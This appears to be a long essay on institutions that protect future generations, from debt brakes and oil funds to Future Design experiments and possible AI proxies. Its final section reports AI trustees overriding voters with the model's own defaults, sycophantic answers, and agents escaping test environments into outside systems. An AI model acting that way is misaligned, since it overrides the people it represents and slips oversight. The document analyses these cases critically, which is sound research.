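Some constitutions protect later taxpayers by limiting how much the government can borrow. Germany's "debt brake", adopted in 2009, capped federal borrowing at 0.35% of national output in normal times, or about €15 billion in 2024. Supporters say such limits stop governments from leaving unfair debts to later generations. Critics quoted by Averchenkova and colleagues reply that the limits force governments to cut spending during recessions, and that they discourage investment that later people would value.

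In November 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government had broken the debt brake by moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The ruling protected future taxpayers from debt, but it also removed money that would have helped protect them from warming.

In March 2025 parliament relaxed the limit. It exempted defence spending above 1% of output, allowed the federal states to borrow, and authorised a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects over twelve years. That averages about €42 billion a year, almost three times the old limit. The change needed a two-thirds majority. An election had just given parties outside the political centre enough seats to block it, so the outgoing parliament voted before the new one met. The debt brake had survived years of complaint, but parliament loosened it within weeks once the main parties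 agreed. Future Germans will gain little if the government uses the new fund to free money elsewhere for tax cuts.

Poland's constitution caps public debt at 60% of output, but in 2014 the government got around the cap without amending the constitution. It took over about half the assets of private pension funds, mostly its own bonds, and cancelled those bonds. Recorded debt fell by about 150 billion zlotys, but in return the state took on more pension promises, which the cap does not count.

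Switzerland's rule has lasted better. Voters approved it in 2001 with 85% support, and it allows more spending in a recession and less in a boom. Pfeil and Feld compared Switzerland with a synthetic control and concluded that the rule had substantially improved the government's budget balance. This is good evidence that the rule affected deficits, but it does not show whether Switzerland also gave up useful investment.

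### Why Norway kept its money and Nauru lost it

A fund can save part of the income from oil or minerals for people who will live after the resource has run out. Most of these funds have a rule meant to stop people alive today from spending the money before then.

| Fund | Main rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | The state's net oil income goes into the fund, and governments aim to spend only its expected return | It was worth about 21 trillion kroner at the end of 2025 |
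| Alaska | The constitution reserves at least 25% of mineral royalties and protects the capital | The capital remains, and residents have received yearly payments from the earnings since 1982 |
| Nauru | A trust invests phosphate royalties for the time after mining | Most of the money had gone by 2004 |
| Chad | A 1999 law reserved 10% of certain oil revenues for future generations | The government abolished the fund in 2006 |
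| South Sudan | The constitution requires a fund for future generations | The fund was still not fully operating in 2026 |

Norway's central bank invests the fund entirely abroad, so ministers cannot use it to rescue a factory in their constituency. It also publishes every investment. The government can withdraw money only through the national budget, where opposition parties and journalists can see it. Since 2001 governments have aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which was estimated at 4% a year until 2017 and 3% since. If the 3% estimate is right, a fund of 21 trillion kroner can supply 630 billion a year without shrinking.

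Norway's spending rule is a political guideline that a simple majority in parliament could abandon. Parliament has kept it partly because the main parties agree on it and partly because the fund grew so fast that even 3% of it became a very large sum. Norway was also a rich democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, so the rule does not fully explain the fund's success.

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 21 square kilometres, became independent in 1968 and soon took control of its phosphate mines. Mining eventually stripped most of the island. The government put part of the income into a trust, which was worth more than A$1 billion by around 1990 and owned hotels and a Melbourne skyscraper. But the government ran large deficits and borrowed against the trust's property to cover them. It also lost money on investments, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. It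 published few reliable accounts. When it could not repay its loans in 2004, creditors took the properties.

Nauru's trust failed because the government could spend its value by borrowing, without withdrawing money. A limit on withdrawals would have had to cover borrowing too to prevent this. In 2015 Nauru created a new fund with foreign donors, who help supervise it, and agreed not to withdraw money until the 2030s. The donors can stop the government from raiding the fund, but they are also present governments with their own interests.

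Chad's government ended its fund more openly. The World Bank had made the fund a condition of supporting an oil pipeline. Once the oil was flowing, the government needed the World Bank less, and it abolished the fund to spend more on other things, including security. The World Bank suspended its loans but could not restore the fund.

Whether Norway's oil fund protects future generations well depends on which people are counted. It will probably leave later Norwegians much richer than they would otherwise have been. But the money comes from selling oil and gas, and people in other countries will bear most of the resulting climate damage without receiving any of the income.

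### The dead-hand objection

Any device that binds later generations is open to the complaint that it lets the dead rule the living. Thomas Jefferson made this complaint in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, when the American constitution had been in force for only months. His argument has roughly these steps.

1. The earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and enjoy what it produces without damaging it. The dead have no rights over the earth.
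2. One generation is to another as one independent nation is to another, so it cannot bind its successor without consent.
3. Judging by the death rates of the time, most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead about 19 years later.
4. Every constitution, law and public debt should therefore expire after 19 years, unless the new majority renews it.

Madison replied that the living owe something to the dead who built their roads and won their wars, and that a government that expired every 19 years would never become stable. He also thought that people who leave a law in place tacitly accept it. According to the editorial in Intergenerational Justice Review, the political theorist Shai Agmon criticises step 4 on Jefferson's own terms. Someone who reaches voting age a year after a renewal must live for 18 years under laws they never approved, and people who voted against those laws must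 live under them too.

The objection still has force against clauses that are hard to amend. Suppose that in 2080, 60% of Bhutan's people want to turn forest into farmland and take the country below the constitution's minimum for forest cover. If an amendment needs a three-quarters majority, the other 40% can stop them under a rule set by the people who wrote the constitution in 2008. The majority may have a good reason that nobody foresaw, such as a famine.

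An answer also follows from Jefferson's first step. A person with usufruct may pick the fruit but may not cut down the orchard, because someone else will need it. Jefferson concluded that no generation may run up debts it cannot repay in its lifetime, so his argument supports limits on borrowing even though it opposes permanent constitutions. The same reasoning supports limits on other losses that later people could not undo. For example, people in 2080 could still decide to fell a forest that Bhutan had kept, but they could not bring back an ancient forest felled today.

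This reply justifies a limit only when the limit leaves later people with more choice than it takes away. It works well for limits that prevent extinctions or keep funds from being emptied. It works less well for a fixed percentage of forest or debt, since later people may know better what the figure should be. IGJR describes clauses ranging from those barely harder to change than ordinary laws to "eternity clauses" that nobody may amend. González-Ricoy prefers regular constitutional conventions to clauses that expire automatically, provided the conventions are inclusive and citizens approve the results. A convention every 25 years could adjust Bhutan's 60% forest requirement without leaving the forest unprotected in between.

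Germany's experience in 2025 suggests that constitutional rules often bind later generations less tightly than Jefferson feared. The debt brake constrained governments for sixteen years, until a determined majority changed it. That should reassure anyone who worries about the freedom of later generations, but it also means that a constitutional clause cannot protect those generations when people today broadly agree to spend their money.

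### Who chooses the judges and fund managers

Judges and fund managers are better protected from the next election than ministers are, but living politicians or voters choose nearly all of them. Members of Germany's Constitutional Court serve a single twelve-year term, so they don't need to please anyone to keep the job. But the two houses of parliament elect them by a two-thirds majority, which favours candidates acceptable to the main parties. Montana's Supreme Court justices must win elections, yet they ruled for the young plaintiffs in *Held*. This shows that elected judges can resist a legislature, though Montana's voters also live under the constitution the judges were enforcing.

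Courts also depend on living people to bring cases. Our Children's Trust, an American non-profit, represented the plaintiffs in both *Juliana* and *Held*. Its lawyers and donors therefore helped decide which threats to future people reached a judge. If no living group cares about a harm, such as a slow leak in 5,000 years, it may never lead to a lawsuit.

Fund managers have even less freedom to choose their goals. Norway's central bank decides which shares the fund buys within limits set by the finance ministry, and parliament can change those limits. In November 2025 parliament suspended the rules under which the fund sold shares on ethical grounds, because ministers feared that the rules might force the fund to sell its stakes in the largest American technology companies. The politicians who made this choice answer to today's voters, but it may have protected later Norwegians' savings or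 made those later Norwegians complicit in serious wrongs.

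## Do people decide differently when asked to speak as future people?

Courts and protected funds restrain people who might otherwise spend what later generations will need. Another approach tries to change what people want by asking ordinary residents to imagine living several decades from now and to argue for the people who will live then. Researchers have tested this most often in Japan, where it is called Future Design.

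### How Future Design works

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo conceived Future Design in 2012, according to Nakagawa's *Praxis of Future Design* (2024). In *Future Design* (2019), Saijo recalls suggesting that some living people act as a "Ministry of the Future" and negotiate with everyone else. He then learned that the Iroquois, a confederacy of Native American nations, had long considered the seventh generation to come when making decisions.

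A typical project has five steps.

1. Organisers recruit residents and divide them into groups. Some groups speak for the present, and others become an "imaginary future generation".
2. Members of the future groups imagine travelling to a year such as 2050. They stay the same age, so a 40-year-old argues as a 40-year-old living in 2050, not as a pensioner.
3. They describe the town as they now find it, then look back and say what residents should have done in the 2020s.
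4. Each group drafts its own proposals.
5. The groups meet, defend their proposals and try to agree on a plan.

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan held the first project in 2015. The groups there worked separately for months before debating each other, according to the magazine Atmos. The University of Osaka now lists 18 practical cases, including one in Hamburg. The imaginary future generation has no veto, so a council can ignore whatever the groups agree on.

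### A game played down a chain

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea on students in Japan. They arranged 60 groups of three into twelve chains of five groups. Each group had ten minutes to choose between options A and B and decide how to share the money. The first group in a chain received 3,600 yen for choosing A and 2,700 yen for choosing B. Choosing A also cut both amounts by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged.

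| Every group chooses | 1st group | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3,600 | 2,700 | 1,800 | 900 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Option B | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 13,500 |

Each group could therefore earn 900 yen more by choosing A, whatever earlier groups had done, and later groups could not punish it.

In seven of the chains, one member of each group drew a card with instructions to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. These members still received a share of their own group's money, so arguing well could lose them money. The other five chains had no such member.

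When one member spoke for later groups, 21 of 35 groups (60%) chose the sustainable option, B, compared with 7 of 25 (28%) when no one did. The other members of the groups with this role changed their minds too, and by the end of the discussion 54% of them favoured B, compared with 28% of students in the chains without the role. About three in ten of the students who held the role ended up favouring A.

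The role seems to have mattered most in groups that included someone less inclined to share. A questionnaire identified which students were "prosocial", meaning they tended to prefer equal and generous outcomes. When at least one member was not prosocial, 13 of the 21 groups with the role chose B, compared with none of the nine groups without it. When all three members were prosocial, 8 of 14 groups with the role chose B, compared with 7 of 16 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In the game by Hauser and colleagues, by contrast, voting protected the shared pool only if most players already wanted to preserve it.

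The evidence is weaker than 60 independent decisions would provide, because each group inherited its payoffs from the groups before it and could see their choices on a whiteboard. It is safer to treat each chain of groups as one observation. On average, chains without the role chose B 1.4 times out of five, and chains with it chose B three times. If the role had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 3% of the time. Groups with the role also talked for almost six minutes on average, compared with three and a half for the others, and the extra discussion may have changed some decisions.

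### Replications and failures

Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*, ran a version of the game in Bangladesh and found that the role had no effect on people in cities. Rural participants chose the sustainable option much more often than urban ones, which the researchers attribute partly to a larger share of prosocial people in the countryside.

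*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) tested a version without group discussion. Each player first took the position of the next generation and said what they wanted the present one to do, then returned to their own position and decided. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made players 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

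Kuo and colleagues tested the method on an actual policy question in an online survey of 950 people in Taiwan. They asked a random half to imagine taking a time machine to 2050 and to write about the air, scenery and daily life they found there. These respondents then imagined returning to the present as representatives of future generations. Everyone compared four possible carbon taxes with no carbon tax. People who had done the exercise were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to choose each tax, although they were told that it would add NT$11,000 (about US$400) per person to yearly electricity bills by 2050.

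Nobody in the survey had to pay the tax. The exercise also ended by reminding people that present emissions affect the future climate, while the control group went straight to the policies. That reminder alone might have changed their answers. *When money is not enough* (Testori, 2026) found, in two experiments with more than 2,200 players in total, that just knowing a later generation would be affected encouraged sustainable choices.

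Exercises that mainly ask people to picture the future have done less well. Kuo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which imagining future living conditions did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents AI-generated letters from the future. The parents felt more empathy for later generations, but the letters had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations.

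Kuo and colleagues suggest that the donation experiment failed because nobody told the participants to act as representatives. That would fit the results from Japan and Taiwan, where participants were asked to represent future people as well as imagine the future. But this explanation came after the results were known, and it doesn't account for the findings from Bangladesh's cities. A direct test would randomly assign some people to imagine the future and others to represent future people.

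Saijo co-wrote the Japanese and Bangladeshi studies of the game, so tests by researchers with no stake in his method are especially valuable.

### Water bills in Yahaba and Suita

Yahaba is the best-known case in which the method may have changed a real decision. According to Japan SPOTLIGHT, the town's waterworks date from 1966 and need expensive repairs, but it is hard to win support for higher charges because residents tend to take water for granted. The Future Design Research Center, which promotes the method, reports that citizens in a Future Design project proposed raising the water rate and that the town did so. In 2018 the mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" and created an office to continue the work.

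Citizens rarely ask for higher bills. But the people in this project had already taken part in an earlier one, so they may have been more interested in the future than their neighbours. Many other Japanese councils are also raising water rates because their pipes are ageing and their populations are shrinking. Yahaba might have done the same without the project, perhaps later or with more complaints.

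*Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception* (Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a random sample of residents in Suita, a city near Osaka that had already raised its water rates. The 696 respondents answered questions about water policy as themselves, read an explanation of Future Design, and answered again as residents of 2050. The second time, they considered the current rates cheaper than they had at first and were more willing to accept an increase. The average increase they would accept rose only from 30% to 33%, a difference that could be due to chance.

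Everyone answered in the same order, and no comparison group answered twice without changing perspective. Some people may have changed their answers because the explanation revealed what the researchers hoped to see. A simpler reason for the shift is that, to someone speaking from 2050, a higher bill in 2022 is a cost other people have already paid, while the new pipes are still in use. The survey therefore shows that people can recognise what later residents would want from them, but it is weaker evidence that they will pay for it.

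### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies also involve ordinary people in long-term decisions, but their members usually speak as themselves. Organisers select them by lottery, often adjusting the result so the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. Members hear from experts, discuss the subject over several weekends and vote on recommendations. They don't have to seek re-election, which removes one cause of presentism.

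In *The Politics of Non-Existence*, Setälä (2024) argues that politicians can fail future people either by misrepresenting their interests, through ignorance or bias, or by understanding those interests and neglecting them. She thinks inclusive discussion is a good remedy for misrepresentation because participants can challenge each other's claims, but that it may do less about neglect when helping future people requires sacrifices now. In a master's thesis, *Climate crisis, intergenerational domination and representation of future generations*, Ojanen (2019) is more optimistic, arguing that panels that hold such discussions do lead to more long-term policies.

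There is some evidence that assemblies are willing to recommend sacrifices. Jonas Lage and colleagues compared the proposals of European climate assemblies with governments' own climate plans. Measures to reduce consumption, such as restrictions on flying, made up about 39% of the assemblies' proposals and 8% of the governments'. The members may have cared more about the future than ministers did, or they may have felt freer because they would not have to defend the measures at an election.

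Governments differ widely in how many of a panel's recommendations they adopt. In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed nearly 300 panels of randomly selected people on all kinds of subjects, but could find out what had happened to the recommendations in only 55 cases. Authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 42 of these (76%), all of them in 20, and none in six. These figures probably overstate how often authorities follow a panel's advice, because an authority that ignored its panel has little reason to keep records.

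France's climate convention is a less encouraging case. In 2020 its 150 members made 149 proposals, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to take forward all but three "without filter". According to a count by the environmental news site Reporterre, by early 2021 the government had adopted about 10% of them unchanged, had weakened or altered 37%, and had rejected the rest. The government claimed a much better record, partly because it counted measures it had adopted only in part.

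Ireland's assembly made 13 recommendations on climate change in 2017, and at least 80% of its members supported each one. The recommendations included higher taxes on activities that produce a lot of carbon. In 2020 parliament passed a law to raise the carbon tax every year until 2030. The assembly may have reassured politicians that voters would accept the increases, but Ireland also had European emissions targets to meet, so the assembly cannot be credited with the whole change.

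### Discovery or projection?

People who speak for 2050 may be discovering what later people need, or they may be attributing their own ideals to them. In Yahaba, a group of residents speaking as future residents proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park in honour of Kenji Miyazawa, a writer who died in 1933. Later residents may well enjoy the park, but the idea came from people who love his books now. In Suita, respondents expected a smaller population and a weaker economy when they spoke as people living in 2050 than when they made predictions as themselves, although they had learned nothing new about 2050 in between.

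The laboratory game tests whether people will act on future interests they already understand. Everyone knew the later groups wanted more yen, and the instructions showed exactly how much each choice would cost those groups. The game therefore could not show whether the role helps people discover future interests, and its results are evidence about neglect rather than misrepresentation.

Supporters can reply that neglect is often the main problem. We can know that people in 2050 will need working water pipes without guessing their tastes. But this reply covers only basic needs. Aino and Pekka could both speak sincerely as residents of 2500 and still disagree about when to close the nuclear repository.

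The usual choice of year also makes the task easier. A 30-year-old who answered the Suita survey in 2022 will be 58 in 2050, so many participants were partly speaking for themselves, as well as for their own city. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two large experiments in which people chose more sustainably when future members of their own group would benefit, and more selfishly when outsiders would. In one experiment, the groups were Japan and China. So a method that makes people more generous towards future residents of their own town might do little for people on a distant coast in 2300.

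### Pressure, stakes and time

Participants may also choose the sustainable option because they think researchers want them to, a problem known as experimenter demand. Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that students in Japan may have felt pressure to play the role as their professors expected. In Taiwan, participants who had done the exercise were more likely to support a carbon tax if they expected others to condemn them for doing nothing, which also suggests social pressure.

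One reply is that the pressure is part of how the method works. If a neighbour speaking for 2050 makes people in a town meeting ashamed to vote for cheap water, the shame affects a real decision. But organisers would need to recreate that pressure where decisions are made. In the laboratory, one person in three spoke for the future. To match that, about 67 members of Finland's 200-member parliament would need to do the same, and parties and lobbyists would be pressing them to stop.

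The stakes in the laboratory were also tiny. Choosing the sustainable option cost each student about 300 yen (US$3), while a carbon tax or pension reform can cost a household hundreds of dollars a year. People might take the role more seriously when more is at stake for later generations, but a higher cost also gives them more reason to abandon it.

The students chose within ten minutes of taking on the role, and the Taiwanese respondents chose immediately after the exercise. Kuo and colleagues cite a study that found persistent changes in what people ate, but most of the evidence covers only a single session. A short-lived effect might be enough for a decision that is hard to reverse, such as approving a nuclear waste site. It is less useful for a water rate or a carbon tax, which later councils and parliaments can cut once the effect fades.

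### A new viewpoint or new powers

Future Design needs politicians' cooperation but takes no authority away from them, so they have less reason to close it down than the Knesset had to leave its commissioner's post empty. A small town can also afford it. But it depends on participants continuing to care about future people after the session ends. By contrast, STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, could hold up Posiva's licence whether or not ministers cared about the distant future.

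A commissioner with the power to delay a bill may use it to protect living voters or advance a private agenda, rather than to protect future people. Asking people to speak as future people might therefore be most useful when they already have power. For example, before approving a reservoir, a council could ask a third of its members to argue as residents of 2080, and publish its reasons if it rejected their advice.

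Living people would still control the exercise. Organisers choose who takes part, which year they speak from and what information they receive, and each choice can affect the result. For example, participants speaking from 2050 will probably worry about pipes and pensions, while those speaking from 2500 may worry more about buried waste.

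## Could AI systems represent future people?

A council could ask an AI system to speak for the people who will be alive in 2050, instead of asking residents to imagine living then. Most proposals rely on a language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by searching files or sending messages.

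### What "long horizon" means

Developers often describe their newest systems as having long horizons, which sounds like a qualification for a trustee. The phrase can mean three different things:

- **Task length:** how long a piece of work the system can finish
- **Weight on distant outcomes:** how much a benefit in 2100 counts in its decisions compared with the same benefit today
- **Persistence:** whether it will still pursue the same goals in several decades

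Only task length has a well-developed measure. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed human experts on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

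These figures measure how long tasks take people, not how far ahead a model plans. If the doubling continued for just over three years, a model could finish work that would take a person 30 years. But that ability would not show how much weight the model gave to people living 30 years later.

Task length may also be a poor guide to how well AI does messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces. The models did worst when METR tested their judgement. METR's staff found none of the new evaluations the models designed useful, and the models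 were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of a trustee's work requires this kind of judgement, because decisions such as when to close a nuclear repository have no known correct answer to check against.

There is less evidence on how models weigh distant outcomes. In 2024, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people when choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The models' patience also varied with the language of the question. Both models are now old, and choosing when to receive a reward is different from choosing between one's own welfare and a stranger's.

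Nobody has measured persistence over decades, because language models have not existed that long. Developers also replace them quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had released Astra 6.2 by late November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. A council that appointed the first version as its proxy would have had three months to judge whether the new one would give the same advice and decide whether it should take over.

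### The case for an AI proxy

An AI system has no election to win, so it lacks the motive that most often leads politicians to neglect the future. It can also draw on geology, medicine, law and public finance in a single answer, whereas Israel's commissioner had to cover twelve subjects with a staff of up to four. It could comment on every bill and attend every council meeting. Fewer than half of the proxies in Rose's survey helped draft policy, which an AI system could do without a larger office.

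An AI proxy for future people would probably be cheap, though heavy use of agents is expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day in October, which would be $600,000 over 250 working days. A proxy that only read bills and wrote comments should cost far less.

An AI proxy would not face elections, but it would still be tied to commercial interests, because a company has to build the model and wants to sell it. When the Welsh commissioner asked ministers to stop approving data centres, he threatened the plans of the industry that AI companies depend on. If ministers had asked an AI proxy for advice instead, its supplier would have had a stake in the answer.

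In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) made an early proposal, which they called "AI Voice". They distinguished a right to speak in a discussion from a right to decide, and combined the two into four roles. The examples in the last column apply those roles to the repository at Olkiluoto.

| Role | Can it speak? | Can it decide? | Possible use at Olkiluoto |
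|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Reserve time on the agenda for risks after 2100 |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Model possible leaks and advise ministers |
| Optimiser | No | Yes | Divide a research budget using fixed criteria |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Argue about the licence and vote on it |

Scheuermann and Aristidou had few real cases to draw on in early 2024. One was a London exhibition in which the conservation charity WWF used AI to narrate possible futures for Britain's environment. Scheuermann and Aristidou wanted outside experts to help decide which rights an AI system should have, and warned that giving a system the right to decide raised difficult questions about moral and legal responsibility. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) goes further and argues that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions but could help citizens find information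 and debate it.

### An experiment with AI delegates and trustees

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested AI systems as both delegates and trustees. They used a language model to invent 100 varied American voters, each with a short biography. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then voted on behalf of each one on two sets of policies. Experts broadly agree about the first set, which included vaccination and cutting carbon emissions. The second was more contested and included immigration and the minimum wage.

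As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored the voter's welfare from 0 to 100 after a "yes" and after a "no", in each of six five-year periods. The researchers combined the scores using

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is welfare in the first five years, u₁ is welfare in the next five, and α (alpha) sets how much later periods count. The trustee chose the vote with the higher total. Other versions used just two scores, one for the short term and one for the long term.

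Suppose a "yes" to a carbon tax starts with a score of 30 and gains 10 each period, while a "no" starts at 60 and loses 5. If α is 1, every period counts equally and "yes" wins 330 to 285. If α is 0.5, equivalent to a discount rate of about 15% a year, "no" wins about 109 to 77. The model's forecasts are the same in both cases, so the researchers' choice of α decides the vote.

Giving more weight to the long term moved votes towards the experts' position on most topics where experts agree. The trustees supported restricting carbon emissions for nearly 100% of the invented voters, compared with 75% for the delegates. But on contested policies, the trustees' votes moved towards the model's default, meaning the position it took when it was not representing anyone. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of votes matching that default rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for more immigration across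 the four models rose from 59% to 92%.

The change was much larger for Republicans than for Democrats. On contested policies, 19% of the votes delegates cast on behalf of Republicans matched the model's default, compared with about 62% of the votes trustees cast. For Democrats, the share fell slightly, from 92% with delegates to 86% with trustees. The defaults on these policies tended to be liberal, so the trustees mostly overruled conservatives.

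Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off between better-informed votes and more biased ones. But on the topics where experts agree, every model's default view already matched theirs. A trustee that only moved towards its default view would therefore have produced both results, without any special insight into the long term. A stronger test would use questions on which the experts are right and the model's default view is wrong.

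The experiment also has little bearing on people not yet born, because it covers 30 years of one voter's life. The voters are invented, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served them well. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the larger model from each company showed a bigger gap between the two roles on contested policies than the smaller one. There is therefore no reason to assume that more capable models will be less biased.

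### Agents that speak for living people

Several projects have since built representatives for real people. Users of *Habermolt* (2026), a public platform, give an interview to an AI agent, which then takes part in discussions while they are away. They can check and correct its output at any time. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) considers similar agents that would vote on shareholders' behalf.

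The largest test so far comes from Google DeepMind, an AI developer. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three methods in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them after a short interview, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. They considered sending an agent about as fair as speaking themselves, and generally agreed that it had represented them accurately, though one participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

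These results suggest that people will accept an AI representative for some purposes, but they depend on participants being able to judge the agent, which future people cannot do. Anthis and colleagues also ran 1,000 discussions using only simulated people. These agents were much too agreeable, and they settled on a written policy so quickly that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. If an AI system reports that simulated residents of 2150 approve of a policy, their approval may reflect the same readiness to agree.

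Trials in which a model represents future people are harder to find. Powdthavee and colleagues came close when they showed American parents letters from the future, but they tested whether the letters changed the parents, not whether they were right about later generations.

### The validation gap

Researchers can test a model of a living person in steps. Call her Maria.

1. They interview Maria and use her answers to build a model of her.
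2. They put 100 new questions to Maria and the model separately. If the answers match on 85, the model is 85% accurate on those questions.
3. They show Maria the 15 mistakes. She explains them, and the researchers improve the model and test it on fresh questions.
4. They let the model replace Maria in a group discussion, and check whether the group reaches the same decision as it does with her.

Researchers cannot interview someone who will be born in 2150, so they have no answers to compare and nobody to correct an AI system's mistakes.

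The fourth step matters because a model can imitate someone's opinions and still affect a group differently. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, therefore define a good representative by results. In simplified form, they measure

error = difference between V(outcome with the real person) and V(outcome with the model)

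where V is the value of the outcome to the people taking part. The model need not copy Maria's jokes or spelling if the group would reach an equally good decision for everyone. But an evaluator needs the real person's behaviour to calculate the first term, and for people not yet born it is missing.

Validating a simulation is difficult even when it can be compared with real people. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens discussed whether to finish building two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to recreate that discussion with AI agents and compare each stage with the panel's surveys. It found that three things can occur without one another: the agents' debate looks like a real one, their opinions match the population's, and they change their minds because of what others say. A convincing debate between simulated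 residents of 2150 would therefore be weak evidence that real residents would argue the same way.

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a mathematical model of what an AI representative does when it lacks information. On average, it expresses the position

λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where θ (theta) is the person's true position, μ (mu) is the AI system's starting assumption about people in general, and λ (lambda) rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. Suppose Maria's true position on some scale is 80 and the starting assumption is 40. If λ is 0.75, her representative will express 70. If she reveals nothing, λ is 0 and it will express 40, and it would do the same if her true position were 10.

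Chen et al. wrote about living colleagues, but their formula suggests that a representative of people not yet born would express only the starting assumption, because those people can reveal nothing about themselves. In the same theory, people who disagree with a colleague reveal more about themselves to stop the group's decision from moving away from them. Unlike living people, future people could not respond to an AI proxy in this way.

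Asking living people to rate how well the model represents people in 2150 would test it only against present opinion. Training the model on those ratings could make matters worse, because language models already tend to give answers that users want to hear. The model might learn to portray future people as grateful, like Ameerah, the imaginary child who praises today's readers in the Welsh commissioner's annual report.

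Researchers could run a better test by training a model only on text from before 1926, asking it what people in 2026 would want, and comparing its answers with surveys. Poor answers would be a good reason to distrust a modern model's claims about what people will want in 2126. Accurate answers would be somewhat encouraging, provided no later text had leaked into the training data, but values might change differently over the next century.

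The gap is also narrower for facts than for values. An AI system's forecast of how fast copper corrodes can be partly tested within decades, and engineers can check its calculations now. Neither check is available for its claims about what people in 2500 will value.

### Whose values the model would bring

Future people cannot supply their own values, so an AI proxy must get them elsewhere. Its training data is text by living and dead people, and some groups have written far more of it than others. The developer chooses which answers to reward, and whoever runs the proxy writes its instructions, including how far ahead to look and what to protect.

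Anthis and colleagues show how much these last choices can matter. In 5,947 discussions between agents for simulated people, they randomly varied each agent's instructions and the model behind it. Agents moved the final budget closer to their own person's wishes when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four other companies' models, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. An organiser could therefore make future people more or less influential by choosing a different supplier or asking for shorter messages.

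Instructions can also settle a dispute before the proxy starts work. If Finland told an AI proxy to minimise the chance of a leak after a government collapse, the proxy would probably agree with Aino that Posiva should close the tunnels in the 2120s. If Finland told it to keep as many options open as possible, it would probably agree with Pekka that the tunnels should stay open until 2300. The two human proxies would then have to argue over how to word the instructions.

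One remedy is to use several proxies with different models and instructions, and publish their disagreements. This would expose some hidden assumptions, but the proxies might still share others. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's own views during a debate. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of AI trustees could spread the same errors everywhere. For example, Finland can still get it right if a Welsh commissioner misjudges what later people need, but the two countries may make the same mistake if both rely on the same model.

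### Do AI agents keep to their mandate?

A private trustee who exceeds the powers in the trust's written terms is in breach, even with good intentions. An AI proxy would also need to stay within its authority, and incidents in 2026 give reason to doubt that it would. Anthis and colleagues note several in which groups of agents left their developers' test environments and gained access to outside companies' systems.

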